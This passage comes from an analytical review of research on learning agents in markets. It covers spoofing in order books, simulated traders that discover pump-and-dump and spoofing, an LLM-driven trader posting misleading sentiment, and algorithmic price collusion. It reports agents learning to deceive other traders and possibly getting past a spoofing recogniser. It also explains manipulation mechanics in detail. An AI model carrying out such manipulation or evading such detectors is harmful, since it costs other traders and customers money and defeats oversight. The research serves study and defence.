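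Cartea and colleagues used five-second data to look for both motives in a market maker holding two shares in a sell-heavy book. For Amazon, spoofing was optimal only at values of α where the market maker preferred the large order to fill. For Cisco, the market maker preferred a fill at lower values of α, but over a range of higher values spoofing was optimal and the market maker preferred no fill.

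The preprint called both patterns spoofing. The February 2024 slides and the thesis use the narrower definition, so the two-step example, in which the market maker wants a fill, counts as manipulation but not as spoofing.

García Arenas distinguishes spoofing from ordinary market making, which also involves buying a share and selling it at a profit, by the size of the order. In the model, only one share of a large order can fill, so a market maker with no interest in the tilt would have no reason to post one. But in a real market a large order can trade in full, and a trader might post one because it wants all the shares.

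### What removes the incentive

Cartea and colleagues derive a threshold for α above which the best policy excludes spoofing whenever the market maker holds or owes shares, because of the risk of a fill. Their formula gives a threshold of about 3.8h for Apple at five seconds.

That guarantee has little practical value. Starting with no inventory, a market maker can earn at most 2h by buying one share and selling it again, and it incurs a penalty of at least α for holding the share in between. With α above 2h, it would never open a position. Cartea and colleagues say that α must in practice be several orders of magnitude smaller than the spread, or the firm would not want to make markets. Their formula is only an upper bound, and spoofing may stop being worthwhile at a much lower α, as it does in the two-step example. But the theorem does not identify a value of α that prevents spoofing and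 still leaves the firm willing to make markets.

The incentive to spoof also disappears as the spread shrinks to zero. The profit from the sequence shrinks with the spread, but the penalty for holding shares doesn't. When the spread is zero, the market maker can sell immediately with a market order at no cost, so it has no reason to wait for a limit order to fill. In the two-step example, both ends of the winning range are multiples of h and shrink to zero with it. Real spreads stay positive because market makers need to cover the cost of holding inventory and their losses to better-informed traders.

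### How realistic the assumptions are

The large order expires before the next step, yet the model assumes that the tilt is still there. Cartea and colleagues explain this by saying that other traders add orders on the same side and take time to react. This is more plausible over half a second than over five. When Apple's book was buy-heavy, it was also buy-heavy half a second later 52% of the time, compared with 23% when it had been neutral. After five seconds the figures were 32% and 29%, so the earlier tilt barely predicted the later one.

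Theorem 3 in the preprint drops the assumption that a large order always works, and instead lets it produce the wrong tilt with probability κ. Spoofing can still be optimal if the large order makes the intended tilt more likely, and each of the other two less likely, than it would be without the order. For most of the stocks, this condition allows κ to be between 0.2 and 0.5. For Cisco and Intel, the large order has to be more reliable, with κ below a limit of between 0.04 and 0.2, depending on the interval.

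In the two-step example, the large buy can be the best opening move even if it doesn't always tilt the book. Suppose it tilts the book half the time, and the market maker sees the result before placing the second order, selling if the book tilted and buying if it did not. The large buy is then the best opening move for α between about 0.006h and 0.023h. Even a small chance of tilting the book leaves some range of α where the large buy is best, because in this model a large order costs no more than a small one.

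The model's most generous assumption is probably that a large order can't trade in full. García Arenas tested a version in which up to two shares of a large order can fill, with a one-share fill twice as likely as a two-share fill. In simulations based on Amazon and Cisco data, the best policy still involved manipulating the book. It also did when prices had a slight trend and when the market maker could post orders at three price levels on each side. With a fixed horizon of 30 steps, manipulation could occur at any point, but it occurred mostly when inventory was close to zero. None of these tests allowed a large order to trade in full.

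The evidence on fill probabilities is also indirect. Cartea and colleagues measured how often orders filled when other people's orders, most of them presumably genuine, had tilted the book. A spoofer's orders might not have the same effect, especially if they are cancelled seconds later. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025) estimated the response to new orders. It used data from cryptocurrency exchanges to predict price moves from the size of new limit orders and their distance from the best price.

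The model also leaves out a cost of trading in a tilted book. Imbalance helps to predict prices, so a buy order that fills in a sell-heavy book often fills just before the price drops. In the model, the market maker earns h on that purchase, and the price is equally likely to rise or fall afterwards. García Arenas argues that if large orders moved prices for a while, manipulation would become more profitable, since round trips would earn more. This is right for tilts that the market maker creates, but the sequence often begins with a purchase in a book that is already sell-heavy, where the omitted price drop would reduce the market maker's profit.

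The theorem shows that spoofing is optimal for some values of α, and the firm chooses α. Cartea and colleagues do not estimate the values that real firms use, and their objective contains no penalty for being caught. *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order-Driven Markets* (Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, 2020) models an investor who spoofs on purpose and weighs the gains against an expected fine. The investor spoofs less as the fine rises. A learning algorithm would do the same only if its designer included the fine in its objective, and a designer who never thought of spoofing would have no reason to do that.

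### Two learning market makers

Cartea and colleagues also simulated two market makers in the same book. The first had an α of 0.0001, and the second, which was less risk-averse, had an α of 0.00001. Two large orders on the same side tilted the book as much as one, and two on opposite sides offset each other. The researchers counted spoofing sequences in 10,000 runs of 50 steps each.

The researchers compared three cases. In the first, each market maker traded alone. In the second, both used policies learned offline from the one-trader model, so neither took account of the other. In the third, both started from those policies and continued with Q-learning while trading against each other. This training ended when neither policy had changed for 100,000 steps. They repeated the training 1,000 times and simulated each result ten times.

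The published figures for trading alone seem to be in the wrong columns. A lone market maker that starts with four shares should have the same average throughout the table, but under the printed headings the first market maker has two different averages (14.52 and 17.37 for Amazon at half-second steps). The mismatch disappears, for every stock and interval, if the first three figures in each row belong to the first market maker and the last three to the second. The table below uses that order for Amazon at half-second steps.

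| Starting inventories | Market maker | Alone | Both trained offline | Both learning online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | First | 27.0 | 30.7 | 21.3 |
| 0 and 0 | Second | 32.4 | 32.8 | 32.1 |
| 4 and 4 | First | 14.5 | 16.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 and 4 | Second | 17.4 | 18.3 | 15.2 |
| 4 and −4 | First | 14.5 | 22.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 and −4 | Second | 14.5 | 18.3 | 14.4 |

When trained offline, both market makers spoofed more together than alone. Each could exploit a tilt the other had created, and their large orders rarely offset each other. Cartea and colleagues report that spoofing fell when both started with the same inventory, which they describe as a failure to coordinate. With the columns in the corrected order, that fall disappears for Amazon and almost disappears for Cisco.

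When both kept learning online, the second market maker spoofed about as often as it did alone, or a little less. The first spoofed less often, and almost stopped when it started with inventory. For Cisco at the two shorter intervals, its average amount of spoofing was zero. Cartea and colleagues conclude that the algorithms learned to coordinate, with the first market maker letting the second create an imbalance in the order book and profiting from it.

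That may be right, since using someone else's tilt avoids the risk of a large order filling. But optimisation failure could produce the same numbers. Cartea and colleagues acknowledge that Q-learning is not guaranteed to find a best policy when another learner keeps changing the environment. Random experiments could also have moved the first market maker from a good policy to a worse one. The researchers counted spoofing sequences but did not report profits. Comparing the first market maker's profit with the most it could have earned against the second would help to separate the two explanations.

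### When other traders respond

The theorem assumes that other traders react to a tilted book in the same way however often it misleads them. Real traders would presumably notice that large orders kept vanishing and start to discount them. García Arenas accepts that fill probabilities could then change, perhaps repeatedly and without settling down. The theorem's conditions can be tested again at any point by re-estimating those probabilities. They held in April 2023 data, but that does not show that spoofing would still be profitable once many algorithms had learned it.

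*Spoofing in Equilibrium* (Williams and Skrzypacz, 2021) builds an equilibrium model on a classic account of how market makers set prices when some traders know more than they do. In an equilibrium, each trader does the best it can given how the others behave, so the victims know that spoofing exists and allow for it. According to García Arenas's summary, the paper shows that spoofing can persist even then.

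Suppose a genuine large buy order raises the chance of a price rise from 50% to 70%, and a spoof carries no information. If half of all large buy orders are spoofs, a large buy order still implies a 60% chance of a rise. Traders should react less than they would if every order were genuine, but they would lose money by ignoring large orders. Each extra spoof weakens the signal that spoofers depend on, so spoofing can limit its own growth without disappearing.

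This gives some support to the theorem of Cartea and colleagues. C1 and C2 require only that orders on one side fill more often than orders on the other, so they would still hold if other traders reacted more weakly, unless the difference disappeared completely. But a weaker reaction would reduce the profit from spoofing and probably the range of α for which spoofing pays. The equilibrium result does not depend on learning either. It concerns traders who know what they are doing, and doesn't show that a group of learning algorithms would reach such an equilibrium.

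In Williams and Skrzypacz's model, spoofing also makes prices slower to reflect new information and more volatile, and it widens spreads. García Arenas cites a study of Canadian shares that found the first two effects where spoofing occurred, but no strong sign of wider spreads.

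## Simulated traders that discover manipulation

Researchers have used simulated markets, where manipulation costs no one real money, to test whether learners reach manipulative policies like the one in the spoofing theorem. In most of these experiments, a learner trained for profit ended up manipulating. But few researchers worked out what the best policy was, so it is often unclear whether the learner had found that policy or just a profitable one.

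### Profiting from one's own price impact

Tsaknaki and colleagues provide the clearest comparison with a best policy. They studied a simpler manipulation than spoofing, in which a trader buys shares and then sells them again. This can make a profit when the purchases raise the price by more than the sales lower it.

This can happen if price impact grows more slowly than the size of the trade. For example, if a trade moves the price by the square root of the number of shares, four purchases of one share each raise the price by 4 units, from 100 to 104. One sale of four shares then lowers it by only 2, to 102. If each trade takes place halfway between the prices before and after it, the four shares cost 100.5 + 101.5 + 102.5 + 103.5 = 408 and sell for 4 × 103 = 412. The trader has made 4 units and holds no shares. If impact were proportional to size, the sale would push the price from 104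 back to 100, the shares would sell for 4 × 102 = 408, and the trader would make no profit.

This kind of opportunity is called *dynamic arbitrage*. Under the definition that Tsaknaki and colleagues take from Huberman and Stanzl (2004), it exists if a trader can start and end with no shares over a given number of trades and make a positive expected profit purely from how its trades move the price.

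In the simulated market, a trade of v shares moves the price permanently by θ × v^δ. The exponent δ is 0.1, so impact levels off even faster than a square root. The trade itself takes place at the price before that move, made worse by a temporary cost of c × v per share. Under this rule for costs, the square-root example earns 10 − 20c, which is a loss if c is above 1/2. But the trader can then trade in smaller amounts. If it multiplies every trade by λ, its profit is

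10λ^1.5 − 20cλ²

which is positive for any small enough λ. With proportional impact the profit would be 10λ² − 20cλ², and if c is above 1/2, no size of trade helps.

### How close the learner came to the best manipulation

The learner had two neural networks, one to choose how many shares to trade and one to estimate how good the choice was. It was trained on 500 rounds of 21 steps each. Its inputs were the time, the price and its own inventory, and did not include the impact formula.

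Tsaknaki and colleagues compared it with two strategies computed from the true formula. The first was the best they found in searches from 500 random starting points, which is strong evidence, but not proof, that nothing much better exists. The second could only buy at one steady speed and then sell at another. They also tested a trader that knew the form of the formula but had to estimate its numbers from 500 or 5,000 simulated large orders. The table gives average profits over 1,000 test rounds, in ten-thousandths of a unit of money.

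| Volatility per step | Best strategy found | Two-speed strategy | Learner | Formula estimated from 500 orders | Formula estimated from 5,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0020 | 23 | 13 | 5 | −1,071 | 13 |
| 0.0030 | 25 | 14 | 5 | −2,562 | 1 |
| 0.0168 | 48 | 32 | 11 | −5,942 | −4,082 |

The learner's average profit was statistically significant at the two lower volatilities. At a volatility of 0.0030, the best strategy's average profit was five times larger than the learner's but not statistically significant. The learner held much smaller positions, so its profits varied less and were easier to distinguish from zero. Statistical significance is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent has optimised.

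At the highest volatility, no method made a significant profit, and the estimated formulas often produced significant losses. This is also the most realistic row, since Tsaknaki and colleagues took that volatility from Microsoft's share price in April 2018. Manipulation is still profitable on average in this market, but the profit is very hard to detect. Volatility doesn't affect the expected profit of a fixed strategy, and the researchers' formula puts the two-speed strategy's expected profit at about 10 in every row, so the 32 in the last row is mostly luck. With the variation they report, a trader would need about 55,000 round trips to be confident that even the best strategy makes money.

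Noise hurt the trader that estimated the formula more than it hurt the learner. With 500 orders to learn from, the estimating trader made errors that led to large losses at every volatility. The learner skipped the estimates and looked directly for trades that scored well. A firm's software could therefore discover, through practice, a manipulation that the firm's analysts had failed to find by calculation.

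The learner bought at each of the first 20 steps and sold everything at the last. According to the formula, steady buying followed by a single sale can earn at most about 5, so the learner did about as well as that pattern allows. Buying for 18 steps and spreading the sale over the last three would have doubled its profit.

This pattern may arise because the reward, as printed, gives credit for buying, while the rules make the learner sell everything at the end. Tsaknaki and colleagues also trained a version with the sign of the price term reversed, which matches real cash flow. That agent sold first and bought back at the end. In this market, swapping the buys and sells in a strategy does not change its expected profit, so both rewards led to a manipulative round trip. But the researchers report only the second version's trades, not its profits, and their comparison with the best strategy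 uses the first version.

### Manipulation in cycles

*Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (Zhou, Chen and Wei, 2026) describes a larger simulation that also depends on curved price impact. One large institution trades a single stock alongside 20,000 small traders who tend to buy after the price has risen. A small neural network sets how much the institution buys and sells each day. An evolutionary search tried many versions of the network and favoured those with the highest return over 2,000 trading days.

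The institution learned to manipulate in cycles of about 222 days. It bought heavily for about 26 days, then spent 38 days buying and selling at the same time to push the price up, sold gradually over 130 days, and waited 28 days for the price to settle. In 20 test runs it went through 8 to 11 cycles and earned an average return of 37.7%. Buying and holding lost 33.4%, and simple rules that followed or opposed recent price moves roughly broke even or lost a little.

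Zhou and colleagues describe these cycles as the optimal solution. They use control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time, to show that the most profitable policy should switch sharply between full buying and full selling. That supports the general shape of the strategy, but the trained network was not the best available. After the same amount of training, a simpler network with fewer than a third of the adjustable parameters earned about 50% on average, compared with about 40% for the original.

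The main text gives the reward as the final return, but the supplement mentions a bonus for completing cycles. This could have undermined the result, since a learner rewarded for cycles has not discovered them. Zhou and colleagues therefore retrained the network without the bonus. It still produced 6 to 11 cycles, and its realised profit rose from 43% to 51%. The bonus seems to have sped up the search without creating the behaviour.

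The claim in the title, that square-root impact is necessary, is narrower than it looks. Zhou and colleagues derived it from a simplified set of equations, in which replacing square-root impact with proportional impact removes the self-sustaining cycle. They did not train a new agent in a market with proportional impact. They also found that institutions with too little capital to sustain a cycle could still trade profitably, so the absence of a cycle does not show that manipulation has stopped paying. (Their account of proportional impact is inconsistent too: the abstract has it making the market of small traders stable, while the main text has it making that market unstable.)

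In the simplified equations, the cycle continues even without the small traders. The institution is then trading against a formula for the price, much as Tsaknaki and colleagues' learner did.

### Why a backtest can miss manipulation

Firms often evaluate a trading program with a *backtest*, which calculates what the program would have earned on recorded prices. The program's trades cannot change those prices. Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, tested how much this matters.

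The simulated market has 900 ordinary traders, whose orders depend on a share's fundamental value, recent price trends and random noise. The learner is a list of 800 instructions, each to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing, and it contains no representation of a strategy. A *genetic algorithm*, a search method modelled on natural selection, scored 10,000 lists by profit, kept the best 400, and replaced the rest with new lists, made by mixing good lists and changing some instructions at random. It repeated this for 1,500 generations, or 15 million runs of the market.

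When the learner's trades moved prices, it bought heavily near the start of the winning list. The rising price attracted traders who follow trends, and their buying kept the price rising after the learner had mostly stopped buying. The learner then sold at the higher price. This strategy is a form of *pump and dump*.

In the backtest, the learner faced the price history that the same market produced without it. The winning list mostly bought shares while they were cheaper than their fundamental value, which is ordinary investing. The learner could not have discovered pump and dump, because its purchases did not raise the price. The best policy was to buy whenever the price was below 10,000 and sell whenever it was above, because the simulation valued all remaining shares at 10,000 at the end.

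The objective was profit in both cases, and only the environment changed. A firm that trains its software only on recorded prices is therefore unlikely to produce an agent that manipulates through price impact. If the firm switches to a simulator that responds to trades, perhaps to make training more realistic, the agent could learn to manipulate. It could also learn this if it keeps training after the firm connects it to a real exchange.

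A backtest is also a poor way to check an agent that learned to manipulate prices in another environment. Its early purchases would not raise the recorded prices, so they would look like bad trades, and the test would show neither the profit nor the harm. Checking for this kind of manipulation requires a market whose prices respond to the agent's trades.

Mizuta calls the manipulation an "optimal investment strategy", but it was only the best list the search found among 3^800 possible lists. Mizuta ran the full search only once, with the same random numbers in every market, so the winning list works only for that particular course of events. The ordinary traders were also unusually easy to influence, because each one's weight on price trends could be as high as 100, while the weight on fundamental value could not exceed 1. Mizuta argues correctly that a single case is enough to show that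 manipulation is possible, but it doesn't show how easily a learner would find it in a market where traders react less to price trends.

### A learner that discovers spoofing

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd gave a learner more sophisticated opponents. The simulated exchange had 500 traders who bid at random around a private valuation and 500 who compared the price with their own estimate of value. It also had ten fast traders who predicted price moves from the order book, and they were the only ones a spoof could fool.

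The learner used Q-learning, with a reward equal to its realised gain or loss minus a small charge for each request to the exchange. Its inputs were a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it held shares and whether it had unfilled orders. It could buy at once, sell what it held, place a bid slightly below the current price, cancel its orders, refresh its bid or do nothing. The reward did not refer to spoofing. After ten simulated days of training, the learner made most of its money by spoofing the fast traders.

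Byrd then tried to train the behaviour out. This required a *recogniser*, a neural network that scores a trader's last 20 actions from 0 to 1 for how much they resemble spoofing. Byrd trained it on 2.6 million sequences from simulated traders, about 3% of them from a hand-written spoofing program. The only inputs it needed for each action were whether it was an order or a cancellation and whether it concerned buying or selling. On sequences not used in training, it missed one case of spoofing and raised 36 false alarms.

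The altered reward for closing a profitable position is

r' = r × (1 − recogniser score)

If the agent makes $100, the profit counts in full when the score is 0 but as only $10 when the score is 0.9. Changing the reward to guide what an agent learns is called *reward shaping*. Byrd also tried leaving the reward unchanged and making the agent less likely to choose an action that would raise the score.

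The table shows average results in dollars per simulated day. The column for order-book traders leaves out the trader closest to the exchange, which Byrd reports separately.

| Trader under test | Its profit | Result for each order-book trader | Recogniser score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest program | 517 | −1,654 | 0.000 |
| Learner unable to spoof | 405 | −1,776 | 0.000 |
| Hand-written spoofer | 48,627 | −158,853 | 0.842 |
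| Unrestricted learner | 61,764 | −756,587 | 0.755 |
| Learner with altered reward | 19,987 | −86,130 | 0.072 |
| Learner steered away from suspect actions | 21,871 | −83,964 | 0.043 |

The altered reward cost the learner about two-thirds of its profit. The true cost may be higher, because this estimate uses the unrestricted learner's profit with bids of 2,500 shares, and that learner earned about twice as much with bids of 1,500 shares.

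The spoofing learner's profit was also less than 1% of the losses of the ten order-book traders, who together lost about $7 million a day. Gains and losses in this market cancel out, and nearly all the rest of the money went to the thousand traders who ignore the order book and happened to be on the right side of the trades. A manipulator's profit can therefore greatly understate the losses it causes.

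It is less clear whether the altered reward produced an honest trader. The learner trained on it earned almost 50 times as much as the one that could not spoof, and the order-book traders lost almost 50 times as much. Some of this could come from legitimate uses of its extra actions, such as waiting for a better price, but it could also come from manipulation that the recogniser does not detect. Byrd defines spoofing in the experiment as a high score from the recogniser, and accepts that the method can inhibit only what the recogniser detects. If the learner did find another way to mislead the order-book traders, it was optimising the new objective as successfully as the old one.

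Byrd concludes that the unrestricted learner found spoofing to be the optimal strategy. The evidence is that this learner beat the hand-written programs and the learner that could not spoof. But Byrd did not compute the best possible policy, so the results show only that spoofing was far more profitable than the known alternatives.

The experiment fills one gap in the theorem about order books, which uses a model where at most one share of a large order can trade. In Byrd's market, other traders could accept the whole of a large bid. Byrd thinks the unrestricted learner's occasional disastrous losses happened when they did. Spoofing was still the more profitable strategy on average.

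### Influence outside the order book

A trader can also influence prices by talking about them. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, gave a learning trader a second output that set the tone of its social media posts, from extremely negative to extremely positive, and a language model wrote the posts. The trader's reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio, and it had no information about what the second output did.

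The posts went to a simulated feed. Another trader read a sample of it about once a minute, used a separate language model to classify each post as positive, negative or neutral, and bought or sold accordingly. Both traders used a simulated exchange that replayed real Nasdaq orders for eight companies and one fund.

The learner earned an average of about $533 a day when it could not post and about $803 when it could, an increase of 50%. Its profit rose for seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that the learner had learned to use its posts to steer the other trader in a profitable direction. In one post, the language model accused other traders of a pump and dump and described a sale of 10,000 shares that had not happened.

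These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. Profits varied by thousands of dollars from run to run. If the 180 runs in each test were independent, the difference of $270 would be only about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily arise by chance. Both tests used the same five days, so a paired comparison might give a clearer answer, but Byrd does not report one. The trader that read the posts lost only about $2 more per day, so very little of the extra profit came directly from it. Byrd also does not show that the learner's posts turned positive when it was trying to sell. The results also come from the same hour of trading that the learner had trained on.

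No one computed the best policy in this market either. At most, the experiment suggests that posting may have been profitable and that a learner could learn to do it without being told to mislead.

Sometimes the payoff from manipulation comes from outside the market. A *financial benchmark* is a published figure, such as an average of recent trade prices, that determines payments under other contracts. Suppose a trader holds a contract that pays $1,000 for each point the benchmark rises. If it loses $300 on overpriced purchases that raise the benchmark by half a point, it gains $500 on the contract and makes $200 overall.

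*An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman) first simulated benchmark manipulation with traders that followed fixed rules. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) added manipulators that learned their strategies through deep reinforcement learning. The manipulator did worse in the market itself but more than made up for it with gains from its contracts. The traders as a group also gained less from trading with one another, but their total gains rose when the manipulator's contracts were included. The losses therefore fell mainly on outsiders with contracts on the opposite side.

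*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a survey, describes this learner as trained to maximise profit and says that it misled others about market conditions. But the other simulated traders did not use the benchmark, so the manipulation did not require anyone in the market to believe anything false. The incentive was also easy to find, because the learner's profit included payouts from contracts tied to the benchmark. The result shows that manipulation was profitable under that objective, but not that it was the most profitable policy.

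### What the researchers supplied

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) is the oldest of these studies. It gives the strongest grounds for calling the agent's policy optimal, but the weakest for saying that the agent discovered manipulation. It modelled an investor moving across a small grid, with one square blocked to represent too few people wanting to trade. The investor could make an honest move or a "manipulative" one, which shifted the blockage. Each step towards the target carried a penalty, and reaching it brought a reward.

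The researchers solved the grid exactly from its known rules, so the resulting policy is certain to be optimal. From one square, spoofing reached the target in two moves, while the honest route took four. When they raised the cost of a manipulative move from 1 to 4.53, as a fine might, only honest moves remained optimal. Making manipulation less reliable had less effect. Even when it shifted the blockage only 10% of the time, manipulation was still among the best actions in some squares.

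But the manipulative moves and their effects were built into the model, so the calculation could only determine when to use them. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues also say that they chose grids on which manipulation could be optimal, and that it might not be optimal on others. An exact solution proves that manipulation is the best policy in the model, but that may be a result of the designers' choices.

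Later researchers left more for the learner to work out, to varying degrees. Mizuta's learner could only buy, sell or wait, so it had to assemble the manipulation itself. Byrd's spoofing learner had no single "spoof" action, but it had the same actions as the hand-written spoofer, including one that placed a large bid just below the market. A learner that had to choose every price and quantity would have had many more possibilities to search.

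Zhou and colleagues wrote a rule that lets the institution raise the price by trading with itself, and another that halves the small traders' reactions while it is selling. They removed these rules one at a time and the trained institution still profited. Removing the first rule even raised its return from 36.7% to 39.7%. At the other extreme, *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) models manipulation by rewarding agents for following price momentum and for trading a lot, so an agent that manipulates is doing what the researchers rewarded it for doing.

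Whether a simulated trader discovers manipulation depends as much on the other traders as on the actions available to it. Spoofing works only if someone reads the order book. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, by Wang and Wellman, simulates a market in which some traders ignore the book and others use it to predict prices. In most of these experiments, the traders who can be misled follow fixed rules. Byrd's order-book traders kept reacting to large bids while losing hundreds of thousands of dollars a day, which real firms would not do.

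Fixed opponents make manipulation easier for a learner to find and make the profits look larger and more lasting than they would otherwise be. The numbers in these studies are therefore poor forecasts for real markets. The studies are better evidence about the learners, because they show that an ordinary training method can find a manipulative policy when the market allows one, without anyone asking for it.

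Byrd suggests replacing the trader that follows social media with one that learns when to trust it. This might show how much manipulation it takes before traders ignore the feed. The test would be fairer but harder to interpret, because the best policy would change as the other traders learned.

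## Pricing and trading experiments: learned collusion and learning errors

When two sellers let learning algorithms set their prices, the prices sometimes settle well above the competitive level. The algorithms may have learned that a price cut would start a price war, or they may have failed to learn that a price cut would raise profits. Customers overpay in both cases, and an observer cannot identify the cause from the price alone. Economists have designed experiments to separate the two explanations. These experiments are the most direct tests so far of the difference between harm from the best policy and harm from failed optimisation.

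### What "optimal" means when rivals also learn

Most of the experiments use a pricing game that the same sellers play repeatedly. In each period, every seller chooses a price without seeing the others' current prices, customers buy, and each seller learns its own profit.

In a very small version, two sellers each pay $2 to make a unit and can charge either $8 or $7. Ten customers each buy one unit from the cheaper seller, or split evenly between the two if the prices are equal. The table shows what one seller earns in a period.

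| | Rival charges $8 | Rival charges $7 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges $8 | $30 | $0 |
| Seller charges $7 | $50 | $25 |

If there were only one period, each seller would earn more by charging $7, whatever its rival charged. Both would therefore charge $7 and earn $25 each, although they would earn $30 each if both charged $8. Both charging $7 is a *Nash equilibrium* because each price is a best response to the other. A *supra-competitive price* is higher than the price competing sellers would set if each maximised its own immediate profit, such as $8 here.

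Repetition can make $8 worth charging. Suppose the rival charges $8 until somebody charges $7, and then charges $7 for ever. A seller that cuts its price earns $50 once and $25 from then on, while a seller that sticks to $8 earns $30 every period. With a discount factor of γ, sticking to $8 is at least as good if

30 / (1 − γ) ≥ 50 + 25γ / (1 − γ)

which is true when γ is 0.8 or more. But if the rival would go on charging $8 regardless, the best policy is to charge $7 every time.

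A seller's best policy depends on its rival's policy, so when the rival is learning too, "optimal" can only mean a best response to the policy the rival ends up with. Many pairs of policies may be best responses to each other. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, cite the "folk theorem" of game theory, under which equilibrium can produce a wide range of profits if players are patient enough. Cartea and colleagues could work out what any successful learner would do in their one-trader market, but nobody can do that here from the sellers' objectives and the customers' demand alone.

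*Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) named the two explanations for high prices. In *genuine collusion*, sellers keep prices high because each has learned a strategy that punishes a rival for undercutting. In *spurious collusion*, they keep prices high because they miss a chance to earn more.

Spurious collusion is an optimisation failure because each seller could earn more by undercutting the other. Yet both earn more than they would if both had learned properly. A firm usually fixes bad software because it loses money, but this failure causes no loss for the firm to notice.

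### Algorithms that punish a price cut

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment that set off most of this debate. Two Q-learning algorithms sold similar but not identical products and chose among 15 prices. Each algorithm could see both prices from the previous period, so it faced 225 possible situations and had 3,375 values to estimate. The algorithms chose at random at first and explored less over time. A session ended when neither algorithm's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 periods.

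The researchers measured the result with the *profit gain*:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0% means full competition, and 100% means the sellers earn as much as a single monopolist would. Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, the gain ranged from 70% to 90%.

High profits could still have come from bad learning, so the researchers held one algorithm's final strategy fixed, solved for the best response to it, and compared that response with the strategy the other algorithm had learned. In their main set-up, both algorithms played an exact best response in about half of the sessions. On average, an algorithm's payoff was only 0.2% below what it could have achieved, often because the ideal price lay between two of the 15 available. Cartea and colleagues reported no such check for their two learning market makers.

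The researchers then forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period and let both follow their learned strategies afterwards. The other algorithm cut its own price in the next period, and both prices then rose back to their old level, usually within five to seven periods. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, the rival cut to about 1.54 whatever the size of the forced cut. This punishment made the forced cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and the algorithm forced to cut lost 3–4% of its discounted profit on average.

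After a small forced cut, both algorithms lowered their prices further before raising them again. This is evidence against the explanation that prices were just drifting back to a resting point, since they would then be expected to rise without falling further first.

The algorithms also competed when collusion could not be profitable. With a discount factor of 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, and rounding to the nearest available price could account for up to 12%. Algorithms with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish rivals, also made only modest gains.

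Prices stayed high in harder markets, but there was less evidence that the algorithms had learned well. The profit gain was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. When one seller entered and left the market at random, the gain was a little under 60%, but the algorithms played best responses in less than 10% of sessions, and in many cases a price cut would have raised the seller's profit. Some of the excess profit in that market probably came from learning errors.

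### How a stale estimate keeps prices high

The two-price market shows how sellers can charge too much without the threat of punishment. Suppose both sellers use Q-learning with no memory and a discount factor of zero, so that only the current period counts and $7 is always the right price. Each starts with estimates far above any real profit, $60 for charging $7 and $58 for charging $8. Each charges the price with the higher estimate, then moves that estimate halfway towards what it earned. High starting estimates are a common way to make a learner explore, because each price it tries earns less than estimated, which lowers that estimate and leads the learner to try another price.

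| Period | Estimate for $7 | Estimate for $8 | Both charge | Each earns | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 58.0 | $7 | $25 | 42.5 for $7 |
| 2 | 42.5 | 58.0 | $8 | $30 | 44.0 for $8 |
| 3 | 42.5 | 44.0 | $8 | $30 | 37.0 for $8 |
| 4 | 42.5 | 37.0 | $7 | $25 | 33.8 for $7 |
| 5 | 33.8 | 37.0 | $8 | $30 | 33.5 for $8 |
| 6 | 33.8 | 33.5 | $7 | $25 | 29.4 for $7 |
| 7 | 29.4 | 33.5 | $8 | $30 | 31.8 for $8 |

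From period 7, the sellers never charge $7 again. The estimate for $8 falls towards 30 but stays above the estimate for $7, which is 29.4, so $8 always looks better. Yet a seller that charged $7 now would earn $50. The estimate for $7 is too low because it comes from periods when the rival also charged $7, and the seller can correct it only by charging $7 again.

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, traced high prices to this restriction on which values the algorithm updates. If a firm charges $7 and its rival charges $8, a standard Q-learner updates only its estimate of what $7 earns. An algorithm that has the rival's price and information about demand can also calculate what $6 would have earned and update that estimate. In the two-price example, a seller using such an algorithm would calculate after the first period that $8 would have earned nothing,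 and neither seller would ever move away from $7.

Asker and colleagues simulated two firms with a cost of 2 and customers willing to pay up to 10. The firms cared only about current profit. When the algorithms updated their estimates for every price, they soon settled just above cost, but when they updated only the estimate for the price they had charged, they settled far above it. With five firms the problem nearly disappeared. The researchers also partly remedied it by telling the algorithms only that lowering a price never reduces sales. The algorithms could then correct some of their estimates for prices they hadn't tried, which brought prices down far more than random experimentation did.

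In the two-price example, however, a single experiment would be enough. If one seller happened to try $7 after the estimates had settled, it would earn $50 and its rival would earn nothing. Within a few periods, both would charge $7 permanently. This would happen because the learning rate is so high that one period without sales halves the rival's estimate for $8.

With slower learning, sellers can return to the high price through a process that Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) call *spontaneous coupling* in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*. Both sellers start at the high price. One tries the low price, profits from it and begins to use it regularly, and the other soon follows. While both charge the low price, they constantly update its estimated value, which falls. They rarely try the high price, so its estimated value stays close to what it earned when both were charging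 it. Before long the high price looks better to both, and they return to it at about the same time.

The two algorithms experiment independently, but their errors are linked because each one's profit depends on what both do. They end up in a cycle where they cooperate most of the time. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that this cannot happen if each algorithm updates all its estimates at the same speed. They also apply the idea to online advertising auctions, where the algorithms can end up dividing the keywords between them.

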